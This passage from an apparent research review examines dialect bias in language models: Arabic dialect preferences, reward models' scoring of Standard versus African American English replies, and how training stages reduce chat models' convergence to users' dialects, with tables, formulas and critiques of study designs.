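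Four of the models preferred the Cairene version about 80% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B about half the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the nonsense version in around 90% of cases. The models had therefore learned that the Sa'idi forms are real Arabic, but less expected than the Cairene forms, even though the rest of the sentence was usually Sa'idi. In a second experiment, accuracy on exam questions tended to be higher with Cairene forms, though results varied between models.

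A sentence's probability reflects how often similar sentences occurred in training, and Sa'idi is rare online, so this preference, which Eida and colleagues describe as a bias against Sa'idi, is not a judgement of the people who speak it. A matched-guise probe instead has the model read the sentence, then measures the probability it gives to a description of the writer. The two measures can change independently. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, perplexity on AAE tweets fell from 460 to 296 as the models grew, while stereotype strength stayed between 0.087 and 0.105.

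### From an adjective to an assistant's conduct

An association score shows that a model links the form of a text to words that describe its writer, but not that a chat assistant would use those words. The score is a ratio, so it can be high for a word that the model would almost never produce. The method also records a probability where an assistant might have declined to answer, as Llama-3.1-8B did for about 40% of the single tweets.

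Forced choices exaggerate the problem. In a further experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-4 gave *low* a higher adjusted probability than *high* as a description of the writer's IQ for 94.5% of AAE tweets, but also for 83.0% of SAE tweets. The difference between the dialects is informative, but the percentages only show how often one of two words scored higher, not how often an assistant would call a writer unintelligent.

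The adjectives a model associates with dialect writers can even suggest the opposite of the decisions it makes about them. German surveys find that people consider dialect speakers friendly. In the adjective task of Bui and colleagues, models gave the unfriendly words more often to dialect writers in 9 of the 14 significant cases. In the decision task, where the choice was, for example, between a distant new colleague and a chatty one, the models' decisions matched the human view.

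The two tasks' results agreed for most other traits, and the decision task is closer to how a recruiter might use a model. The scenario is still artificial, because the model has no information about the two people except how they write. If it also had a CV or a transcript, dialect might matter less, or it might determine the choice between two otherwise equal candidates. The risk is most immediate in software that ranks people by a model's scores, where a small, consistent difference can change the order even if the model never writes anything a user would recognise as prejudiced.

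## Dialect preferences in reward models

Developers use reward models' scores to train chat models, so a dialect preference in a reward model could change how those chat models write. Mire and colleagues looked for such preferences mainly by scoring SAE and AAE replies to the same prompt. Elle, in *The Dialect Tax*, scored the same reply after SAE and AAE prompts. Usually only the first design measures something that affects training.

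### Four scores for one exchange

If a prompt and a reply each exist in both dialects, a reward model can score four combinations. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | SAE reply | AAE reply |
|---|---|---|
| SAE prompt | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| AAE prompt | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Researchers say that a reward model "prefers" whichever reply it scores higher. Here it prefers the SAE reply by 1.2 points after the SAE prompt and by 0.8 points after the AAE prompt. Its general preference for SAE replies is the average of the two, 1.0. Its preference for matching the user's dialect is half the difference between them, 0.2. If only matching affected the scores, the model would prefer the SAE reply after the SAE prompt and the AAE reply by the same margin after the AAE prompt, so its general preference would be zero.

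These figures don't show ranking accuracy, the percentage of items in which the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one. Measuring that takes a second, worse reply to each prompt.

### What preference data leave open

Developers often train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the scores of two replies into the probability that an annotator prefers the first. For a prompt *x* and replies *a* and *b*,

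P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Now add to every score an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and that difference stays the same:

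[r(x, a) + f(x)] − [r(x, b) + f(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Every predicted choice is therefore unchanged, and no amount of preference data can show which version of the scores is right.

The ideal chat model is also the same for both versions, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Reinforcement learning raises the reward of the model's replies, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting version, π_ref. The best trade-off between the two is

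π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x) / β), which cancels.

A difference in score between two replies to the same prompt does not cancel out. By the same formula, training multiplies the odds of the AAE version relative to the SAE version by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the AAE score minus the SAE score. With a gap of −1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 0.14. If the starting model wrote the AAE version once for every 20 times it wrote the SAE version, the ideal trained model would write it once for every 148 times.

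Unlike the preferences of 1.0 and 0.2, score gaps between prompts change when both scores after one prompt shift by the same amount. For example, adding 2 points to both scores after the AAE prompt in the table makes them 4.2 and 3.4. The SAE reply then scores 1.2 points more after the AAE prompt than after the SAE prompt, instead of 0.8 points less. A comparison between an all-SAE exchange and an all-AAE exchange has the same weakness, since SAE's lead of 1.6 points becomes a deficit of 0.4.

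Some developers, however, train reward models to reproduce absolute ratings, which do contain information about how replies to different prompts compare. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) describes this method alongside Bradley–Terry training. Score gaps between prompts also matter for some uses of the scores. For example, discarding every conversation that scores below a fixed threshold could remove more AAE conversations than SAE ones.

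### Lower accuracy on translated text

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. Some of its labels come from human annotators, and others from pairing a strong chat model's reply with a weaker model's. Mire and colleagues started with 2,985 items and used GPT-4o to remove those containing code, because translating a programming keyword could break a program. They rewrote the prompts and both replies of the remaining 1,843 items with VALUE's grammatical rules and PhonATe's respellings, and assumed that the chosen reply would still be the better one.

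All 17 reward models in the study were less accurate in AAE. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant after correction for the number of models. The average drop was about the same for models built to output scores (4.0 points across 12 models) as for chat models trained with DPO, whose implicit rewards served as scores (3.8 points across five models). InternLM2-20B-Reward, the most accurate model, fell from 89% to 85%, so it made about a third more errors.

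One of the errors that Mire and colleagues print involves a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The chosen reply is a polite refusal and the rejected reply is "1234". The reward model ranked the refusal higher in SAE but "1234" higher in AAE. The program that converted the replies to AAE had heavily altered the refusal, with phrases such as "known to deh owner of deh device", but had nothing to rewrite in "1234". The reversal may therefore be a result of this uneven rewriting rather than a safety failure caused by dialect.

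The same imbalance appears in four of the eight printed errors. In those four, the rejected reply was a number or a one-line refusal, and the program changed at most one word of it. A reward model that lowered its score slightly for each unusual spelling would get such items wrong more often in AAE, even if it interpreted the user's message correctly. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the imbalance may be less common in the full set. Repeating the analysis on items whose two replies changed by similar amounts would show how much of the drop the imbalance explains.

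Many of PhonATe's changes are also mistakes. It turned "ways to manage any negative feelings" into "wase to manned any negative feelings", and "lift each other up" into "lift eat otha up". It also turned "I cannot fulfill that request" into "I cannot fulfill no request", changing a refusal of one request into a refusal of every request. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated PhonATe's versions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. Long, formal chatbot replies are probably harder to convert than those posts.

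Mire and colleagues also found little resemblance to AAE when they ran the translated replies through a dialect classifier that Blodgett's team had built from tweets. The average AAE score was 0.06 for the original replies, 0.10 for the translated ones and 0.39 for AAE texts written or spoken by people. Even the SAE versions of those human texts scored 0.19. The classifier may be poor at recognising dialect in formal prose, but these scores don't show that the program's output resembles what speakers write.

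Rewording unrelated to dialect also lowers accuracy on RewardBench. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of changes to the benchmark's items. The next table shows the accuracy losses of InternLM2-20B-Reward, the only model in both studies.

| Change to the text | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Translation into AAE by rules | 4 |
| Deleting one word from the prompt and one from each reply | 3 |
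| Adding, deleting or replacing a letter in 30% of words | 6 to 10 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 8 |
| Five rounds of translation into Spanish and back | 14 |

The studies used different selections of items, so a difference of a point or two means little. Still, an ordinary paraphrase lowered this model's score at least as much as the AAE translation did. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models have partly overfitted to RewardBench, meaning that they do better on its exact wording than on the same task worded differently. If so, some of the drop in AAE would occur with any new wording. A fairer test would compare the AAE version with a new SAE paraphrase instead of the original.

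### SAE replies score higher whatever the user writes

All 17 models scored SAE replies higher than the translated AAE replies, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. Mire and colleagues don't state whether the prompt stayed the same in this comparison. For 15 models, d is higher than in either of their comparisons with a fixed prompt, which suggests that the prompt changed dialect along with the reply. If so, d includes a difference in scores between prompts, which the preference data don't determine.

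The fixed-prompt comparisons avoid this problem. The SAE reply scored higher on average after both kinds of prompt, with a mean d of 0.62 after SAE prompts (range 0.39 to 0.96) and 0.57 after AAE prompts (range 0.34 to 0.85). If these are paired values of d and the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.57 means that the SAE reply scored higher in about 72% of pairs.

The next table gives results for eight of the models. The last three columns show d, where positive values indicate a preference for SAE. The final column is based on texts that people produced.

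| Reward model | Accuracy in SAE | Change in AAE | d, SAE prompt | d, AAE prompt | d, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 80% | −4 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 89% | −4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 88% | −5 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 82% | −7 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR-10.7B (DPO) | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
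| Tulu-2-7B (DPO) | 72% | −5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.49 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (DPO) | 70% | −6 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

A strong preference for SAE replies was not associated with a large loss of accuracy. RM-Mistral-7B had one of the strongest preferences but lost only 2 points, while BTRM-Qwen2-7B had one of the weakest and lost 7. A model can prefer SAE without losing accuracy because lowering the score of every AAE reply by the same amount does not change how those replies rank against each other.

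Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards SAE even when the user writes AAE. This matches the scores, but the user's dialect hardly affected them. The average preference for the SAE reply was only 0.05 weaker after AAE prompts, and in four of the five DPO models it was no weaker at all. The models therefore showed very little preference for matching the user's dialect. Chat models may behave similarly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six of them favoured SAE continuations even after a passage in AAE.

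Holding the prompt fixed solves the mathematical problem, but translation errors remain. The program generated every AAE reply in these comparisons, and a reward model should give a lower score to a reply that contains "wase to manned". The experiment therefore can't separate a penalty for dialect from a reasonable penalty for garbled text.

### Mixed results on texts that people produced

To avoid the program's errors, Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts produced by people. Groenwold's team had published 2,019 of the pairs, which matched tweets with SAE rewrites, and the remaining 346 came from other online sources and transcribed speech. These texts weren't replies to prompts, so the researchers left the prompt empty and scored each text as if it were a reply.

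The strong preference for SAE disappeared. Six models favoured the SAE versions, nine favoured the AAE versions, and two had no significant preference. Values of d ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE, and the average was 0.07 in favour of AAE.

Natural wording is one possible reason for the change. If reward models were penalising the program's mistakes rather than the dialect, their preference for SAE should shrink on texts without those mistakes, and it did. The tweet pairs have known flaws, as the SAE rewrites are more formal and contain less swearing. These differences should help SAE with a model trained to reward polite replies, so they can't easily explain why nine models favoured AAE.

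The empty prompt is another possible reason. Preference data consist of replies to requests, so a model that has learned to judge whether a reply is helpful may give fairly arbitrary scores without a request. Any term that depends only on the prompt still cancels, because both versions follow the same empty prompt. Length could also distort DPO models' scores, which are sums over all the tokens of a reply. If DPO had made each token of tweet-like text less probable, the longer version of a tweet would get the lower score in either dialect. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from DPO models.

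The texts also rarely resemble anything a chatbot should write. They are tweets, and a preference between two versions of a tweet may not carry over to two versions of medical advice. A reward model could penalise AAE in a formal answer even if it doesn't in casual text.

Wording, prompt and domain all changed at once, so it's unclear from the results which of them mattered. Researchers could narrow this down with a small experiment that runs the SAE versions of the tweets through VALUE and PhonATe, then scores the output with the same empty prompt. If the strong preference for SAE returned, the translations would be the likely cause; otherwise, the prompt or the domain would be the better explanation.

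Mire and colleagues also correlated each text's score with how AAE-like the classifier rated it. They write in the running text that a negative correlation means a model favours AAE, but in the table caption that it means bias against AAE. The caption must be right, because a negative correlation means scores fall as texts become more AAE-like. On the human texts, nine of the 17 models had a negative correlation, and the researchers count these nine as disfavouring AAE.

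The correlations are weaker evidence than the paired comparison because they compare texts on different topics. InternLM2-20B-Reward slightly preferred the AAE version within pairs, but its scores tended to be lower for more AAE-like texts overall (correlation −0.19). Differences in topic could produce that pattern. On RewardBench, the correlations also compare scores across prompts, so they depend on the prompt-specific term that preference data do not determine.

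### One answer, two versions of the problem

Elle tested ten newer reward models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts were 1,200 ReDial problems in SAE and AAE, and the reply was the correct answer, identical in both cases. For problem *i* with answer *yᵢ*, the measure was

Δrᵢ = r(SAE problem i, yᵢ) − r(AAE problem i, yᵢ).

The average gap differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten models. Five gave higher scores after the SAE problems and three after the AAE problems. Averaged over all ten models, the gap favoured SAE by 0.43 points for coding, but favoured AAE by 0.08 for logic and 0.14 for planning. The gap of 0.04 for maths was not significant.

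*The Dialect Tax* describes these effects as small, with d at most 0.25. Each task's d pools all ten models, so preferences in opposite directions partly cancel. Dividing each model's reported t statistic by the square root of 1,200 gives larger effects for some individual models.

| Reward model | Average gap (positive = SAE higher) | d implied by t |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen-3 8B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
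| Ai2, from Llama-3.1 8B base | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Skywork, from Qwen-3 4B | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Skywork, from Llama-3.1 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Ai2, from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | −0.19 | −0.31 |

If reward models scored only content, and the two versions of each problem had exactly the same content, every gap would be zero. The gaps therefore show that the prompt's wording affects the score, but not that a reward model would train a chat model to treat AAE speakers differently. Adding a function of the prompt, f(x), to every score changes the gap Δrᵢ by f(SAE problem i) − f(AAE problem i), which can be any number. For a reward model trained on comparisons, a suitable f could turn a preference for SAE prompts into a preference for AAE prompts without changing how the model ranks replies to any prompt.

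This also suggests a simple explanation for the changes of direction, which Elle calls incoherent. When the training data don't determine a quantity, other influences do, such as the language model the reward model started from. The two Ai2 models based on Llama-3.1 8B fit this explanation. One started from the base version and the other from the instruction-tuned version, and their gaps have opposite signs. This difference doesn't show that instruction tuning reversed a bias with consequences for users.

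A small addition would make the design informative. Researchers could give each problem a wrong answer, *wᵢ*, as well as the right one, and measure how far the right answer leads in each dialect:

[r(SAE problem i, yᵢ) − r(SAE problem i, wᵢ)] − [r(AAE problem i, yᵢ) − r(AAE problem i, wᵢ)].

Each bracket contains only one prompt, so f(x) cancels. A positive average would mean that the reward model separates right from wrong answers less clearly when the problem is in AAE, which would weaken the training signal. Some of ReDial's AAE problems contain mistakes or extra explanations, so researchers would have to check the problems first.

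In another experiment, Elle scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as *wanna* and *lil*, appeared only in the dialect texts, and others, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*, appeared only in the SAE texts. Nine of the ten models gave the AAE-only tokens higher average scores, and the mean d over all ten was 0.24 in favour of AAE. The pattern also held on average for Appalachian, Chicano and Singapore English, but the difference was close to zero for Indian English.

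The prompt is fixed, so the Bradley–Terry objection doesn't apply to this result, but the tokens don't form parallel pairs. *Calculate* is a strange answer to the question, and a model could give it a low score for its meaning, its capital letter or its link with exam questions. The p-values, some of them below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, exaggerate the certainty because they treat hundreds of thousands of scores as independent, although many come from the same token in different tokenizers or reward models. The experiment is still useful evidence against the idea that reward models simply give low scores to words associated with AAE.

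### What holds, and what data would settle the rest

Both studies support the claim that reward models respond to the wording changes that come with a change of dialect. Mire and colleagues also show convincingly that, when a program has produced the AAE text, reward models rank replies less accurately and score the SAE version higher. Neither study establishes a general penalty for AAE, and the results for human-written texts and single tokens mostly suggest the opposite. Neither study involved training a chat model with one of these reward models, so the effect on users has not been measured.

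Mire and colleagues call for preference data written by AAE speakers. To separate the remaining explanations, speakers would need to write requests they might really send to a chatbot, with a better and a worse reply to each. Every text would need an SAE counterpart of the same length and formality. Each item would then have two prompts and four replies, which gives eight scores. With the prompt held fixed, these scores would be enough to measure ranking accuracy, the preference for one dialect in replies, and the preference for replies in the user's dialect.

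AAE speakers should also judge the replies again, once in each dialect. The current approach reuses the original labels for the translated replies, but an answer that works in SAE may sound condescending or false to these speakers in AAE. If they prefer to have an AAE question answered in SAE, a reward model that ranks the SAE reply higher is predicting their choice correctly.

An SAE paraphrase of each item and a casual SAE version with unusual spellings but no AAE grammar would serve as controls. If accuracy fell equally for both controls and the AAE version, the cause would be sensitivity to rewording. If it fell for the casual and AAE versions but not for the paraphrase, the likely cause would be spelling or formality. Only a larger drop for the AAE version than for either control would point to the dialect itself.

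*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a possible source of SAE items. It uses new human prompts instead of prompts from other tests, so familiarity with the exact wording would be less likely to inflate the SAE scores. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

If such a test did reveal a penalty for dialect, developers would have a possible remedy. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra term in its loss,

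α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where ỹ is a paraphrase of reply *y* and α sets the strength of the term. This penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently. On ordinary chat items, it cut the average loss of accuracy over all their text changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. Developers could use SAE and AAE versions of a reply in the same way. But that would train the reward model to be indifferent to the dialect of a reply, which would be wrong if AAE speakers turned out to prefer one.

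## Which variety chat models answer in, and what training does to it

Chat models answer almost everyone in standard English, including people who write to them in a dialect. They do this by default rather than from inability, since they can still produce AAE features when a prompt asks for them. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues traced this default through each stage of training. They also measured whether a training stage discourages matching the user's variety more for some users than for others, which can't be determined from replies alone. Their evidence on the replies is strong, but their evidence on the training stages is more fragile.

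### Measuring convergence without rewarding copying

Convergence is the extent to which a reply takes on the features of the user's variety. Counting dialect features in replies would be a misleading measure of it, because a model can reproduce features by repeating part of the user's message without adopting the dialect, and longer replies have more room for features.

Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests for things like advice, explanations and small talk. Each exists in SAE and six other varieties: AAE, Appalachian, British and Australian English, Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish) and Nigerian Pidgin. Each also has an informal and a formal version in standard English. The team used Multi-VALUE for most of the dialect grammar and word lists for vocabulary and spelling. They then measured convergence in four steps.

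1. They ignore quotations and any run of four or more words that the reply shares with the request. If the user writes "Do y'all have any tips", a reply gets no credit for repeating "y'all have any tips", but it does for "y'all could try a matinee".
2. In the remaining text, a program counts the dialect features and the places where the reply used the standard form instead. The density *D* is the number of features divided by the total of both.
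3. They subtract the average density in replies to the SAE requests from that in replies to the dialect requests. This removes features that a model uses with everybody.
4. They divide the result by the same difference between the requests themselves.

For AAE, the convergence ratio is therefore

[D(replies to AAE) − D(replies to SAE)] / [D(AAE requests) − D(SAE requests)].

Suppose the AAE requests use a dialect feature in 60% of the places where one could occur, and the SAE requests never do. The new text in the replies uses one in 4% of such places after AAE requests and 1% after SAE requests. The ratio is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0) = 0.05, so the replies differ by a twentieth as much as the requests do. A model that wrote equally heavy AAE to every user would score zero, because its replies wouldn't vary with the dialect of the request.

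Some replies have too few places where a feature could appear, so for spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, the team counted features per 100 words instead of calculating densities.

The program that finds the features is the weak point. It wrongly flagged dropped *is* and *are* and missing verb endings so often that the team excluded both, although they are among the most familiar features of AAE. The AAE ratio is based on *ain't*, *y'all*, *finna* or *gon*, completed-action *done*, and multiple negation. Even for these features, the program is unreliable on ordinary replies, where a panel of experts confirmed only 6 of 14 hits. False alarms occur about as often after SAE requests, so most of them cancel out in the third step.

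General measures of style would have missed the pattern. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measures how much models adopt a user's style, using features such as function words. When Kou and colleagues applied this measure to OLMo-2-7B's replies, the results barely changed between varieties or training stages.

### Nearly everyone gets a standard reply

The main experiment covers ten lineages, each a series of public checkpoints saved after successive training stages. Most begin with a base model, followed by supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Many end with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The team also queried five deployed chatbots on 2 October 2026. The table gives convergence ratios for one lineage and the five chatbots.

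| Model | British spelling | Informal SAE | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-2-7B, after fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| OLMo-2-7B, after DPO | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
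| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

DPO lowered convergence to informal English in all ten lineages and to British spelling in nine. Formality is the exception, as OLMo-2-7B still became more formal when the user did, with a ratio of 0.141 after DPO.

The chatbots' replies to Nigerian Pidgin show that alignment doesn't have to make a model answer in the standard variety. Developers may treat Pidgin as a language of its own, and chat models normally answer in the language of the request. If that explains the replies, they are little evidence of how the models would handle a dialect.

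The figures for base models depend heavily on the prompt, because a base model continues text and has no built-in format for answering. Base OLMo-2-7B's ratio for informal English was 0.023 with the table's prompt, which is laid out as a conversation transcript, and 0.413 with a chat format. With 225 real AAE tweets in place of the rule-based requests, its AAE ratio was 0.080 when it continued the text and 0.150 in the chat format. After DPO, the ratio was 0.009. So base models can mirror AAE noticeably, and results from the rule-based requests probably understate how much of this mirroring the later training stages removed.

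After training, the models can still use AAE features when asked. Kou and colleagues told the models that the user writes in AAE, instructed them to reply in the same variety, and compared how often each feature appeared with its rate in real AAE tweets. On average, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used the features at 0.567 of their rate in the tweets, against 0.009 by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 0.588 and OLMo-3-7B 0.411. In OLMo-2-7B, only three of the five main features reached half their rate in the tweets. These figures measure frequency, not quality, and the team cites earlier work in which asking for imitation increased stereotyping.

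A user who wants replies in AAE has to ask for AAE by name. The instruction "Match the user's style and register" raised OLMo-2-7B's convergence to British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104, but it raised the model's AAE ratio only from 0.001 to 0.003.

### What a training stage favours

If two models both answer everyone in SAE, their replies look equally neutral. But training may have pushed one of them away from AAE specifically when the user writes AAE. To look for this, Kou and colleagues compared the probabilities that consecutive checkpoints give to fixed replies. For a request *x* and a reply *y* with |*y*| tokens, the change is

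Δ(x, y) = (1 / |y|) log [ π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x) ].

This is DPO's implicit reward divided by the reply's length, apart from a constant factor. The OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 recipes use this length-adjusted form in training. For the other lineages, the measure only describes what changed.

The team took a model's reply to the SAE request and made a second version of it in the user's variety, with the same content. With two requests and two replies there are four changes. These are invented:

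| | Standard reply | AAE reply |
|---|---|---|
| SAE request | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| AAE request | 0.035 | −0.010 |

The AAE reply gained 0.045 less than the SAE reply after the AAE request, and 0.030 less after the SAE request. The matching bonus is the difference, −0.045 − (−0.030) = −0.015. It is negative because the update favored the SAE reply more strongly when the user wrote in AAE.

This measures the same preference for matching the user as the four reward scores in the previous section, but without dividing by two. If an update made AAE replies much less likely, but equally so for all users, the bonus would be zero.

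The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten lineages. In OLMo-2-7B it was −0.018 per token. If both versions had 100 tokens, the update would have shifted the odds against the AAE version by a further factor of about six for an AAE user, compared with an SAE user. The AAE version was already so unlikely after fine-tuning that the replies hardly changed.

### A contrast that depends on an adjustment

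The team calculated a contrast by subtracting the average bonus for AAE and Singlish from the average bonus for British and Australian spelling. A positive contrast means that the update favoured matching the spellings over matching AAE and Singlish. The table shows five of the ten DPO updates, with values in hundredths of a unit of log-probability per token.

| Lineage | Bonus, British | Bonus, AAE | Bonus, Singlish | Raw contrast | Adjusted contrast |
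|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.9 | −1.8 | −2.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.1 | −3.1 | 1.2 |

"Favoured" is relative. The update of OLMo-3-7B worked against matching British spelling too, only less than against matching AAE.

The raw result is reversed in OLMo-2-32B, whose update favoured matching every variety, and Singlish most of all. Kou and colleagues found that this update raised the probability of unlikely replies in general far more than any other update did, and Singlish and AAE replies are less likely to begin with. They therefore used a regression to estimate the contrast between replies of equal starting likelihood and length. After this adjustment, the contrast is positive in all ten lineages, with a pooled value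 of 0.020 per token (95% interval 0.014 to 0.027).

The raw contrast shows what the update did to these replies, while the adjusted contrast estimates what it would have done if AAE replies had started out as probable as replies with British spelling, which they rarely do. If the probabilities of the two kinds of reply hardly overlap, the adjusted estimate also relies on a straight line fitted across the gap between them.

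The team acknowledges a second difficulty. Writing *colour* for *color* changes one letter, whereas AAE changes the grammar of a sentence, so the contrast could reflect the type of feature rather than the prestige of the variety. Singlish particles such as *lah* are weak evidence against this explanation, because they are vocabulary and, like spelling, affect only single words, yet their bonus had the opposite sign to that of British spelling in seven of the ten lineages. A closer comparison would pair spelling with spelling, such as *colour* with *brotha*, and British grammar with AAE grammar.

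There is no obvious cause in the preference data. Among prompts in the OLMo-2-7B data that the program flagged as AAE, the chosen and rejected replies had equal densities of AAE features in 87% of cases, and the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. The contrast also began before DPO. In OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the raw contrast was larger during supervised fine-tuning.

### Predictions that failed

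Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main experiments and reported the outcome of each. Several of the most important ones failed.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The difference in convergence between prestigious and stigmatised varieties grows more during DPO than during fine-tuning. | It shrank in all ten lineages. |
| Aligned models converge less to stigmatised varieties than to informal SAE. | Convergence to informal SAE also fell almost to zero. |
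| After fine-tuning, replies to AAE, Singlish and Pidgin are more formal than replies to informal SAE. | They were more formal in 2 of 24 comparisons and less formal in 4. |
| On request, models produce at least 70% of dialect features at half their authentic rate or more. | No model did so after correction for the program's errors. |
| Convergence rises steadily as dialect pairs are added to DPO. | It didn't move at any of the planned amounts. |

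The team found a general shift towards standard English in the replies, whereas they had expected preference training to single out stigmatised varieties. Much of the shift was already complete after fine-tuning. The bias towards SAE that Mire and colleagues found in reward models may add to the shift but isn't needed to start it.

The claim that updates are selective rests on the adjusted contrast, which was not registered. The registered contrast gave an estimated pooled effect of 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041. That estimate was bound to be imprecise because it relied on only four varieties to estimate how much varieties differ in general. The ten consistent signs in the later analysis deserve some weight, but the team analysed the lineages separately only after seeing that OLMo-2-32B didn't fit. A better test would use new models and fix the adjustment in advance.

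### Training a model to match its user

Dialect is very rare in preference data, and Kou and colleagues tested the effect of adding some. They repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B with 120,000 of its original pairs plus new ones. In each new pair, the request was in AAE or Singlish, the rejected reply was in standard English, and the chosen reply was the same text in the user's variety. They kept some dialect features out of training to see whether the model would learn to match the user's variety in general or only learn the forms it had seen.

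Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on the untrained features. With 60,000, a third of all the data, convergence rose in all four training runs, by 0.023 to 0.090. But the model also began to use dialect with people who had written in SAE, and in one run its Singlish replies used dialect features at more than nine times the user's rate.

The model had learned from the pairs that more dialect is better. The second attempt, called calibrated accommodation pairs, also included replies with too much dialect. For a dialect user, a reply that uses dialect features about as often as the user does is preferred over both the standard reply and one with features in every sentence. The standard reply is preferred over the one full of dialect when the user writes in SAE.

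| Pairs added to OLMo-2-1B's training | Convergence, untrained features | Singlish density relative to user's | AAE density relative to user's | Dialect features per 100 words for SAE users | The same, when the user asks for SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pairs (control) | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One-sided pairs | 0.045 | 2.59 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated pairs | 0.176 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

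The calibrated pairs stopped the model from imposing dialect on SAE users, with no measurable loss in instruction following. They still failed three of the team's five criteria. The dialect density of AAE replies remained far below the user's, replies didn't track changes in a user's density closely enough, and the model still used dialect with people who explicitly asked for standard English. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was 0.017, below the 0.02 the team required.

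The higher convergence in the last row is also due in large part to the team fixing a formatting fault in the program that builds the pairs. When they rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the corrected program, convergence rose by 0.201, slightly more than with the calibrated pairs, but the Singlish replies had about ten times the user's density. Calibration therefore limited the density without increasing the gain in convergence. Fine-tuning on the matching replies, without rejected alternatives, had no effect on convergence.

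### Understanding a dialect without writing it

A model can improve on dialect benchmarks without starting to write in dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) further trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. Over the two stages, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 56.1% to 65.6% on VALUE and from 56.4% to 64.9% on dialect identification. All three models' output remained almost free of dialect features.

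The VALUE gain may have little to do with dialect. The score fell to 50.3% after the training on varieties of English and rose only after the ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma-3-4B's score dropped from 52.8% to 43.7% over the two stages.

The models wrote in dialect only when the researchers fine-tuned them on replies that Multi-VALUE had rewritten. Human judges found the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's output more dialectal than the ordinary model's in 84% of decided comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance. These percentages are rough because each variety had only two judges.

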